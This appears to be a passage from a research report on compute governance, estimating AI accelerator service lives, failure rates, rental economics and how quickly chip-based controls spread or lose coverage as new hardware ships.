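Verification-only devices would also avoid the lockout at the end of support. Petrie and colleagues favor verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and no compulsory updates, so that chips don't force their users to report to an authority. An old accelerator would then keep running after the last update. Its signed statements would list an outdated firmware version, and an auditor would have to decide whether to keep accepting them.

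## How long accelerators stay in service

How long it would take for replacement to end the built-in controls depends on how long accelerators stay in use. Published estimates range from one year to nine, and much of the spread comes from mixing up accounting life, economic life and service life.

### Accounting lives

Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. The second change cut depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment already bought, by about $900 million, according to TechFinitive's *Longer-lasting servers will save Amazon almost $1 billion*. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, attributed the first change to the company's refining its software to run more efficiently.

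In January 2025 Amazon returned to a five-year useful life for some of its servers and networking equipment. In its filing, reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon attributed the change to "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. At the end of 2025 it was using useful lives of five to six years. At about the same time as Amazon's change, Meta went from 5 years to 5.5, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous compilation.

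Analysts at theCUBE Research put equipment life at Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about six years by 2023. The Microsoft figure is partly a guess, since the company's annual report gives only a range of two to six years. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loan agreements at CoreWeave, a neocloud, also assume six years. Loans secured on GPUs typically run for only three to five years, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), but the shorter term is a sensible precaution for lenders and doesn't mean that anyone expects the chips to be useless by then.

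These figures are weak evidence of how long accelerators stay in service. They cover whole classes of equipment, including ordinary servers and network switches, and theCUBE Research notes that the big cloud companies adopted six-year estimates before most of their AI spending began. Amazon and Meta also changed their estimates in opposite directions within the same year, though both run large fleets of Nvidia GPUs. Management also considers reported profit when making these forecasts.

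Data centers last much longer than the chips inside them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives data centers a useful life of more than 30 years, enough for five successive fleets of chips that last six years each. A control that consists of gates, cameras and inspectors can therefore remain in place far longer than one built into the chips.

### The $176 billion dispute

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of stretching their chips' depreciation schedules to inflate reported profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Oracle's reported profits would be 26.9% too high as a result (Fortune, 2025). According to *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (Friedman, 2026), Burry's premise is that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle depreciate Nvidia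 GPUs over five to six years when the chips' real economic life is closer to two or three.

Zeoli puts the cost of an H100 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. The annual depreciation charge is $6,667 over six years, or $13,333 over three. A company that uses six years when three is right overstates its profit by $6,667 per chip in each of the first three years. If it then scraps the chip, it has to write off the remaining $20,000 at once. If the chip keeps earning, the total charge is the same either way and only the timing differs. Because the fleets are so big, small changes in the estimated life still move large sums. With $1 trillion of GPUs, cutting the life from six years to five would raise the annual charge from about $167 billion to $200 billion. This is consistent with SiliconANGLE's estimate that a one-year change could swing operating income by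 tens of billions.

Nvidia answered with a memo to Wall Street analysts, and Burry stood by his analysis (Bloomberg, *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back*, 2025). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said the company immediately rebooked a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price when their contract expired. Both replies appear in Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that analysts at Alpine Macro also considered the fears overstated.

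Burry replied that he was worried about newer chips rather than old ones, and that the newer chips could become functionally obsolete between 2026 and 2028, according to iTiger's *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo*. The distinction is fair. The A100 spent its first years in a market where a new architecture came out every two years and few companies were buying at today's scale, so its record can't settle what will happen to a Blackwell chip. But its record is relevant to whether new architectures make older chips obsolete, because Hopper and Blackwell both came out after the A100 and neither made it worthless.

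Rental prices are better evidence than statements from anyone in this dispute, because they all had money at stake. Burry confirmed holding put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Nvidia and CoreWeave both benefit if investors believe that GPUs hold their value.

### What happens when the books reach zero

Once a chip is fully depreciated, its book value is zero and the annual depreciation charge stops. Its electricity bill and rent stay the same. The same revenue therefore produces more reported profit, and the chip looks more attractive in the accounts.

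In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 and rented out for 6,132 hours a year (70% of the time) earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. It repaid its $40,000 cost in roughly 17 months. At 2026 contract prices, it would earn about $12,000 a year in years four to six. In year six, the company would subtract $6,667 of depreciation and report a profit of about $5,300. If rents held in year seven, it would report the whole $12,000 as profit, because the chip would be fully depreciated.

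A manager has no reason to switch off a chip just because its accounting life has ended. The owner has already paid for the chip, so the decision depends only on what it will earn and cost from now on.

### Rents since 2023

The price of renting an H100 fell steeply for two years and then rose. These prices come from Zeoli, except for October 2026:

| Date | Price per H100-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
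| Summer 2023 | more than $8 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed transactions |

The fall from $3.60 to $1.70 exaggerates the drop because it compares a spot price, which is for immediate use without a commitment, with a contract price, which is usually lower. The 38% rise over five months is real because both prices are for one-year contracts. Advertised prices are less reliable. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median of 36 listings in mid-October 2026 was $3.53, 29% above what customers were paying on a transaction index.

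Amazon first rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later the chip rented for between $1.02 and $1.58. Zeoli calculates that the price fell by an average of 18% a year.

Zeoli attributes the 2026 reversal to demand exceeding supply. On-demand capacity sold out, and CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s, H100s and the later H200s in the same quarter. Part of the demand comes from running models rather than training them. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that publishes computing price indexes, reports that the cheapest suitable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) completed a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. People who run such models themselves can rent whatever hardware is cheapest for the job, which gives older GPUs a market. SiliconANGLE's analysts describe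 chips spending a year or two on training, then moving to running finished models and later to lighter work.

In August 2026 Intrator disclosed that CoreWeave had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Intrator also said prices for earlier generations were "at or above where it was years ago". That is hard to reconcile with the A100's fall from $4.10, although it may be true of CoreWeave's own contracts.

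The contract shows that a customer expects a 2020 design to be worth paying for in 2029, but not that individual chips will run for nine years. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the chips covered by the contract could be about five to nine years old when it ends.

### When it pays to retire an A100

An owner with spare room in the data center should keep an accelerator running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, made up of $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation, the fee for space, cooling and connections in a data center. At rents of $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, the chip earns about 2.5 to 4 times its running cost.

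That comparison assumes that somebody is renting the chip. The colocation fee is normally due around the clock, so idle hours matter. Let u be the share of hours that the owner manages to rent out and r the rent. Running the chip pays if

u × (r − $0.05) > $0.36.

At $1.02 an hour, the owner needs customers for at least 37% of the time. At $1.58, 24% is enough.

If A100 rental prices kept falling by 18% a year and running costs didn't change, the cheapest offers would reach $0.40 in about five years and the most expensive in about seven. The A100 would then stop covering its running costs between 2031 and 2033, when the oldest ones would be 11 to 13 years old, far beyond a three-year service life. This estimate extrapolates from one chip's price history and ignores repairs.

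Cape Fear Advisors reach the same rule from the lenders' perspective. A rack that already has power, cooling and network connections has almost no use except to sell computing time, so running it is better than switching it off as long as it earns more than it costs to run. CoreWeave and two other operators, IREN and Nscale, also have loan agreements that forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Until the loans end, these companies are less free than most to get rid of old chips early.

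### When power is scarce

Many data centers have no spare power, so their owners should compare what old and new chips earn per kilowatt. Nvidia rates the usual server versions of the A100 at up to 0.4 kilowatts, the H100 at 0.7 and the B200 at 1.0. At the 2026 rents given above, A100s earn $2.55 to $3.95 an hour per kilowatt and H100s earn $3.36 to $3.93.

A kilowatt of H100s earns at most about 1.5 times as much rent as a kilowatt of A100s, the previous generation. If rents followed efficiency, it would earn three to four times as much, because *GPU Useful Life*, a compilation, estimates that each Nvidia generation does three to four times as much work per watt as the last. The compilation concludes that chips two generations old become increasingly uneconomic except for work that can wait. Some customers presumably run small models that gain little from a faster chip, and in a shortage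 others take whatever they can get.

To replace A100s with B200s, the owner also has to recover the price of the new chips. Assume, for illustration, that a B200 costs $60,000 with its share of the server and that the owner wants the money back in four years, at 6,132 rented hours a year. That comes to about $2.45 an hour. Power and colocation fees depend mostly on the number of kilowatts, so they roughly cancel out. The replacement then pays if

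B200 rent > A100 rent per kilowatt + $2.45,

which works out at $5.00 an hour if the A100s are earning at the bottom of their range and $6.40 if they are earning at the top. At a B200 rent of $5.50, an owner should replace the cheapest A100s and keep the best-paid ones. But if the B200s are already bought and waiting for a power connection, their price no longer matters, and they should displace the A100s at any rent above $2.55 to $3.95. The order in which chips and electricity arrive can therefore decide when the old ones go.

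A power shortage makes old chips expensive to keep within a single building, but it also limits how many new chips the market as a whole can install, which raises the rent on old ones. Tom's Hardware names power constraints and legacy infrastructure as the reasons old GPUs stay profitable. A hall designed for A100s may also be unable to deliver enough power or cooling to a rack of Blackwell chips, so the owner would have to rebuild it before replacing the A100s. So far the market-wide effect seems to have been stronger, since A100 rents rose in 2026.

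### How often accelerators fail

Physical failure sets an upper limit on service life. The most widely repeated estimate is one to three years at high utilization, and Princeton's CITP gives the same range. Zeoli traces this estimate to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Goedecke doubts it partly because an architect who knew the actual failure rate of Google's chips could have given it. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that TPUs seven and eight years old were running at full utilization. This doesn't show how many of the original TPUs survive, but some have lasted well beyond three years.

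A second source of pessimism is Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Zeoli attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. At that rate, these 220 interruptions would become about nine per hundred GPUs over a year, which people often quote as a 9% annual failure rate.

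But Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not discarded chips. All the GPUs in such a run work in step, so one fault can stop thousands of healthy chips. After most memory errors, the faulty GPU only needs a restart. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that in a later run on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines. That run had about 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Meta's rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation had fallen from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth most common, because the engineers had fixed specific faults and isolated faulty GPUs sooner. The same kind of chip can therefore look more or less reliable depending on how well its operators manage it.

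Actual replacements are much rarer. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examines Delta, a research cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its operators recorded 14,821 critical errors on A100s and 1,821 on H100s, yet replaced only six GPUs. Over 895 days, they replaced four of the 448 A100s (0.36% a year) that failed to start. Over 146 days, they replaced two of the 608 H100s (0.82% a year) because of memory faults that the chip could no longer repair.

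The difference between these rates and 9% becomes large over time, if each stays constant:

| Annual loss | Basis | Left after 6 years | Left after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | A100s replaced in Delta | 98% | 97% |
| 0.82% | H100s replaced in Delta | 95% | 93% |
| 9% | Llama 3 interruptions, misread as replacements | 57% | 43% |

Two replacements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. By the usual statistical margin, the H100s' true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year, though even at 3%, 83% of them would remain after six years. Delta also does lighter work than a frontier training cluster. About 74% of its jobs used a single GPU, and only 2% used five or more.

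The H100's memory may also age worse than the A100's. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Delta's H100s as on its A100s, mainly because the H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s have 40. When part of the memory fails, the chip can switch to a spare row. Both models have at most 512 spare rows, so the H100 has fewer per gigabyte. The switch to a spare row failed eight times on Delta's H100s within five months and never on its A100s in two and a half years. Five months is too short to tell whether this becomes a serious problem in year six.

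### Titan's faulty boards

The best long-run record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one per node, and ran from 2012 to 2019. For the first few years, its GPUs were more reliable than expected. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that failures began to climb in the second half of 2015 and that, at the worst point, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day.

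*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had one of two serious failures. In 3,093 GPUs, the chip detected memory errors that it could not correct, and another 1,127 GPUs lost their connection to the host computer. Both were typical signs of failing resistors on the circuit board. Failures peaked when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old. The 22% probably understates the failure rate, because Oak Ridge removed many GPUs before they could fail.

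The Titan failures are weak evidence that accelerators wear out after three or four years, because Zimmer and colleagues report that the cause was a manufacturing defect on the card and not in the GPU chip. Heat made the problem worse, and GPUs near the top of a rack failed sooner. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation and also reports that reliability depended strongly on cooling. According to Zeoli, Oak Ridge's next machine ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had an uncorrectable memory error of this kind.

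Titan still shows that a low early failure rate may not last. Someone who measured the failure rate of its GPUs in early 2015 would have predicted many years of service with few failures. Delta's records cover at most two and a half years, so they could miss a defect that appears in year four. If a whole generation of accelerators had such a defect, a control built into them could disappear years earlier than expected.

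A control built into an accelerator would disappear only if the owner replaced the chip with a different model, because a replacement of the same model would contain the same control. By July 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 of the GPUs in Titan. Nvidia had stopped making that model, the K20X, but the laboratory and its suppliers found or manufactured enough of them, and Titan ran for two more years. Repairs like these would keep a control in service for as long as spare parts lasted, even after half the original chips were gone. Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon Web Services that the company had never retired an A100 server, but some of the A100s in those servers may be replacements.

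### Software support and cloud retirements

Large cloud providers often retire old accelerators that still work. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on September 21, 2026, after nine years by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, when it was eight years old, and both providers had retired the K80 when it was about seven. Zeoli points out that neither provider retired any of these chips because they had stopped working.

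These dates mark when rental ended, but a chip can be used internally or go to another owner afterward. Other clouds also keep old chips for longer. In September 2026, Cape Fear Advisors found that the price lists of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle went back to chips from 2014 and 2016. These lists cover every generation the companies still operate. At least one accelerator design was still for rent after about 12 years.

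Software support ends at a similar age. Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's software platform. CUDA 13.0 dropped support for the Volta generation in August 2025, eight years after the launch of Volta's V100. Owners can keep a V100 running on an older version, but new programs will increasingly require the newer one, so the chip will be able to do less of the work customers pay for.

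The end of support matters more for a chip whose control needs regular updates. Nvidia has no obvious reason to maintain such a control longer than it maintains CUDA for the same chip. If Nvidia followed the Volta schedule, a chip that locks without updates would stop working after about eight years.

### How much depends on the shortage

Some of this evidence comes from an unusual market in which customers rent almost any GPU they can find. The failure rates do not depend on this demand, and the cloud retirements depend on it less than one might expect. Azure retired its V100s in a weak market, one month before one-year H100 contracts reached their lowest price, yet the chips had lasted eight years rather than three. A year later, Google retired its P100s, which had lasted nine years, even though rents had recovered.

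The H100 remained economic to run even in the weak market of 2025. At the market's low point, a one-year contract paid $1.70 an hour, more than four times the $0.40 that Zeoli allows for running costs. An H100 bought in 2023 was about two years old by then. Burry's figure of two to three years could still be right for the chips now being installed, but rents would have to fall much further than they have so far.

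The shortage matters most for the A100s, which are already old. If supply catches up, A100 rents halve to between $0.51 and $0.79 an hour, and owners can rent the chips out only half the time, nearly all A100s would lose money. Owners pay colocation fees around the clock, so they would need $0.77 an hour to break even. They would probably retire many A100s in 2027 or 2028, at ages between three and eight, since the last ones were made in 2024. The contract into 2029 would protect some, and owners with cheaper buildings could keep theirs running. If rents halved but owners sold every hour, the chips would still cover their costs.

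"A few years" is therefore more safely read as six to nine years with the first large owner, or less for chips bought late in a generation's sales period if demand falls. Little evidence supports a typical service life of one to three years. A control can also stay in use longer than any single chip, because chips that include it are sold over several years. Nvidia sold the A100 for about four years, so if the last ones stay in service for seven to nine, a feature that first shipped in 2020 will keep running until sometime between 2031 and 2033, even if no later chip includes it.

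## How quickly old chips become a small share of computing power

A control built into AI chips could still be running in 2031 and cover almost none of the world's AI computing power. Old chips' share of the total falls as owners retire them and as manufacturers ship more and faster new ones. The second effect, dilution, occurs even while all the old chips still work, and at recent growth rates it reduces their share much faster than retirement does.

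### A formula for the share

Suppose every accelerator sold so far carries a control, and then all designers drop it from new chips at the same time. Each year's new chips add g times as much computing capacity as the previous year's, and every chip is used for exactly L years. After T years, the T newest of the L yearly batches in service lack the control, and the other L − T carry it.

Set the size of the newest batch to 1. The batch before it is then 1/g, the one before that 1/g², and so on. The controlled share is the sum of the batches that carry the control, divided by the sum of all L batches. Both sums are geometric series, and the standard formula for such a series reduces the ratio to

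controlled share = (g^-T − g^-L) / (1 − g^-L).

For example, if g = 2 and L = 6, the batches in service have sizes 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. After three years, only the three smallest carry the control, and they make up 7 of the 63 units, or 11%. Without growth, all batches are the same size and the share is (L − T)/L.

For a service life of six years, the formula gives these results:

| Years since designers dropped the control | Controlled share, no growth | Controlled share, g = 1.5 | Controlled share, g = 2.5 | Controlled capacity still running, g = 2.5 |
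|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 63% | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 67% | 39% | 16% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 23% | 6% | 94% |
| 4 | 33% | 12% | 2% | 84% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At g = 2.5, the control's share falls to 6% in three years, yet 94% of the controlled capacity is still running. Nearly all of the fall comes from new chips. If the control had first shipped only two years before designers dropped it, none of its chips would reach the retirement age of six until year four. Fast growth also delays most of the retirements, because the last batches with the control are by far the largest. After five years 60% of the controlled capacity is left, and owners retire all of it in the sixth year.

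The dispute over how long chips last therefore matters little for the share when growth is fast. At g = 2.5, raising the service life from six years to nine raises the three-year share from 6.0% to 6.4%. Without growth, the same change raises it from 50% to 67%. Service life still determines when the last controlled chip disappears, however fast the industry grows.

### Recent growth

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, chips with a discontinued control would fall to about a sixth of total computing power within a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically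 significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a temporary lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, from which the company had recorded no sales by the end of its July quarter.

These figures come from a database described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which counts capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that an H100 can perform, so a Google TPU v7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, counts as 2.3. The database starts in 2022, mainly because less information is available for earlier years. According to Epoch AI, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out. The formula gives a similar result. With an unlimited service life, the old share is g^-T, so at g = 2.5 chips more than two years old would hold 16% of capacity and newer ones 84%.

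Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but that makes little difference at this growth rate. Even if every accelerator lasted only three years, retired ones would make up 6% of all the capacity ever sold. The sales estimates are a bigger source of error, since most of their 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The estimates also include chips from delivery, though data centers may not install some of them for months.

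How quickly old chips' share falls depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page that collects the institute's findings, reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled. Old chips' share of the total number of chips therefore falls more slowly than their share of computing power. The number of chips matters to anyone who has to inspect or register them one by one. Old chips' share falls faster when measured by the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on connections between chips. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity, so chips already in service a year earlier could supply at most 22% of the agent capacity and 38% of the computing capacity.

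The formula also assumes that all sales switch to the new design on one day. In practice, a change of generation takes a year or more. The first Blackwell chips came out in 2024, and by January 2026 the H100 had dropped below ten percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip, by then made up most of the capacity Nvidia was selling. The dilution period should therefore start when the new chip takes over sales, not when the company announces it.

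Owners differ widely from the world average. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Old chips keep a larger share where export rules or lack of money limit purchases. In a country whose annual additions grow 1.5-fold each year, a discontinued control would still cover 23% of capacity after three years. If a company stopped buying accelerators, the control's share of capacity in its own data centers would not fall.

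Growth of 2.5 times a year may also not last. Petrie and Aarne doubt that exponential growth will continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year already. Any slowdown would move the result toward the columns for lower growth.

### When a chip leaves frontier training

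Many proposed controls target the largest training runs, so when a chip stops being used in those runs may matter more than its share of all computing power. Epoch AI measured the "frontier lifespan" of chip designs, which is the time from a design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

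Epoch AI measured how long chip designs were used to train frontier models. Among recent designs, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same chip were seven months or shorter, so Epoch AI excluded any design that had trained one within the past seven months, since it might well train another. The five remaining designs from Nvidia's V100 onward had a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, and the median for all twelve was 2.7. Epoch AI considers the recent designs more relevant because each trained an average of 9.3 frontier models, compared with 2.1 for the older ones, which date from before training became an industrial activity.

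Five designs are a small sample. Excluding chips still in use also tends to shorten the result, because designs used for an unusually long time are more likely to be excluded. But developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which lengthens the result. Epoch AI could not determine which chips trained nine of the frontier models, about a tenth of the total, and expects any resulting bias to be small.

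The study also tracks chip designs rather than the individual chips that contain a control. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, and one of the last would have had little time left at the frontier when it reached its buyer. A chip that drops out of the biggest training runs still has plenty of other work, because most AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI at all, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the leading developers. If Rubin were the last generation with some control, the study's median implies that the control's role in frontier training would end around 2030, years before owners retired the last Rubin chips.

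### How long a new control takes to spread

The same formula applies when a control is introduced. If all new chips carry it from time zero, the old chips are the ones without it, and the formula gives the share of capacity not yet covered. With six-year service lives and growth of 2.5 times a year, the control would cover 60% of capacity after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. It would reach 90% after about two and a half years, compared with 4.2 years with growth of 1.5 times a year and 5.4 years without growth.

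Published estimates tend to be longer. The best known is four years for wide deployment after development ends, which Ansari attributes to the 2024 CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. CNAS's summary of the report supports only the development figure of 18 months to four years. It gives no separate figure for deployment and says only that developing and deploying the mechanisms will probably take years.

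Four years for wide deployment looks cautious if growth continues, since at g = 2.5 only 2% of capacity would still lack the control by then. If "wide" means 90% coverage, deployment would take four years at growth of about 1.6 times a year. In a stagnant market, four years would be too optimistic because a third of capacity would still lack the control.

The difference matters because Ansari compares these estimates with a deadline. Governments can require a feature in all new chips only while a few factories make them, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. If development began in January 2027 and deployment then took four years, the feature would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and 2035. If deployment took two and a half years, it would do so between 2031 and mid-2033. Fast growth therefore helps supporters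 of controls, provided that development starts soon.

Petrie and Aarne credit Epoch AI with their figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years for a new generation to displace the old one in frontier development. Both ends of that range match medians in the frontier-lifespan study, so it probably comes from there. But that study counts from the old chip's release, whereas Petrie and Aarne count from its successor's release. If generations are two years apart, a chip that leaves the frontier 3.9 years after its own release does so 1.9 years after its successor's. So if the range does come from that study, their total of 3.7 to 7.9 years should be about two years shorter.

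The forecasting essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives the longest estimate. It interprets the CNAS report as allowing four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof controls, subtracts about one year for progress since 2024, and adds three to five years for replacing the chips in major data centers.

| Source | Development | Spread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, citing CNAS | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |
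| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Not separated | Not separated | 2 to 5 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3 to 7 years | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 12 years |

The essay's estimate of three to five years for replacement seems too long given recent production. If capacity doubles every nine months, the industry ships as much capacity in that time as was in service at the start. It could therefore replace the whole stock in nine months if every new chip went to replacement rather than expansion. Owners would not do this voluntarily, but the calculation shows that factory output is not the main obstacle. How long the controls will take to develop is much less certain than how long they will take to spread, because nobody has yet built a full prototype of the more ambitious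 designs and tested it against attacks.

### Whether covering new chips is enough

Gomes argues that a control doesn't need to reach every chip, only "the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". Gomes's precedents are the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the phase-out of leaded petrol. Both set stricter standards for new production and tolerated old products for years. Gomes admits that old chips outside the rules are a limitation, but expects their share of computing power to fall as new chips spread.

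The formula supports that expectation. If g = 2.5, chips without the control hold 6% of capacity three years after it ships, and the industry would by then produce that much capacity in less than a month. This suggests that a government could cheaply remove the remaining chips at that point by paying owners to scrap them, whereas doing so on the first day would mean replacing every chip in use.

O'Gara and colleagues worry about the stock of chips that builds up before a control ships, because slower development leaves more chips without it. At g = 2.5, the uncovered capacity would grow fourfold during 18 months of development and 39-fold during four years. Once the control ships, the share of capacity it covers rises along the same curve in both cases, but the slower project leaves about ten times as much capacity uncovered.

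Whether a small share of uncovered chips matters depends on what the control is for. The ozone layer responds to total emissions, so cutting most of them achieves most of the benefit, but a rule against dangerous training runs can fail because of one cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so 1,000 of them at half speed would pass the limit in 12 days. That is less than 0.01% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. Even if uncovered chips fell to 1% of total capacity, they would still be far more than enough to break such a rule.

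Scher and colleagues therefore propose a treaty that covers existing chips rather than waiting for their share to shrink. Governments would locate these chips and bring them into monitored facilities, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together elsewhere. Barnett considers chips already sold much harder to track than new production. Barnett adds that untracked chips worsen the problems posed by better algorithms, which let developers train a given model with less hardware, and by distributed training, which lets them use hardware in several places. A fixed stock of untracked chips could therefore become more useful over time even as its share of computing power shrinks.

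Old chips' share of computing power is a better guide for a rule about the largest models of the day. A developer who wants to compete at the frontier needs the newest chips in large numbers. A few percent of world capacity, spread over many owners and several old designs, is a poor substitute. Gomes's argument is therefore sound for controls on frontier competition but not for bans with a fixed threshold.

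Retrofits would directly reduce the stock of chips without controls, and O'Gara and colleagues consider them especially valuable for that reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates a lead time of one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. If a retrofit were ready after two years and a redesigned chip after four, the computing capacity without controls would be about a sixth as large when the retrofit arrived as when the redesigned chip did. A firmware update could come sooner but would protect less well against an owner who attacks the hardware.

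### When production slows or stops

Old chips' share of computing power shrinks more slowly when fewer new chips are added. Suppose designers introduce a control in new chips while yearly additions of capacity are growing 2.5-fold a year, and a shortage then holds additions at their latest level. After three years, 34% of capacity would still lack the control, compared with 6% if growth had continued. If the shortage halved yearly additions from that level, the share would be about 51%. Owners would also retire fewer chips, because old hardware earns more when new hardware is scarce, as A100s did in 2026.

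A treaty could have the same effect on purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, describes a system that tracks each new chip from the factory to a controlled facility. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production, and in the worst case all new chip production could stop. The survey describes that outcome as unlikely, because the concentration of chipmaking that would make a halt possible would also let inspectors monitor every chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a moratorium on chip production among the plans it assesses, and recommends that governments start tracking hardware soon because tracking will get harder if they delay.

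A complete halt in production would freeze the mix of chips in use. If production stopped one year after a control was introduced, about 40% of capacity would lack it. Two years later the figure would still be 38%, even if owners went on retiring every chip at six years. They would probably keep chips longer, because the usual reason to retire a working accelerator is to use its electricity for a better one, and no better ones would be made. Most chips would then stay in service until they failed, and replacement rates below 1% a year on the Delta cluster suggest that most could run well past six years, although spare parts would eventually become a problem.

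If production halted before the first chip without a particular control went on sale, that control would remain in every accelerator in service for as long as the hardware lasted, even if designers had meant to drop it. Designers couldn't correct a harmful control by leaving it out of the next generation, because there wouldn't be one. Governments that halt production would need another way to repair or remove installed controls, such as signed firmware updates.

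Old controls would also become easier to defeat. O'Gara and colleagues rely partly on chip turnover for security, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one generation has to start again when the next one fixes it. They assume that this happens every two or three years. During a halt, attackers could study the same chips for a decade, and a method that worked on one chip might work on all others of the same design.

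## Where replaced accelerators go

A replaced accelerator usually still works, and so does any control built into its circuits. But the first owner's account with the vendor, monitoring software on the host computer and any legal duty to report don't automatically pass to the next user.

### Reuse, resale and scrap

Many chips stay with the same company and move from training to less demanding work. Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimate that this happens after 18 months to three years. Because the owner and the vendor account don't change, a control that reports the chip's location keeps working. A limit on the size of training runs would also stay in force, though it hardly matters for a chip now used to answer customers' questions.

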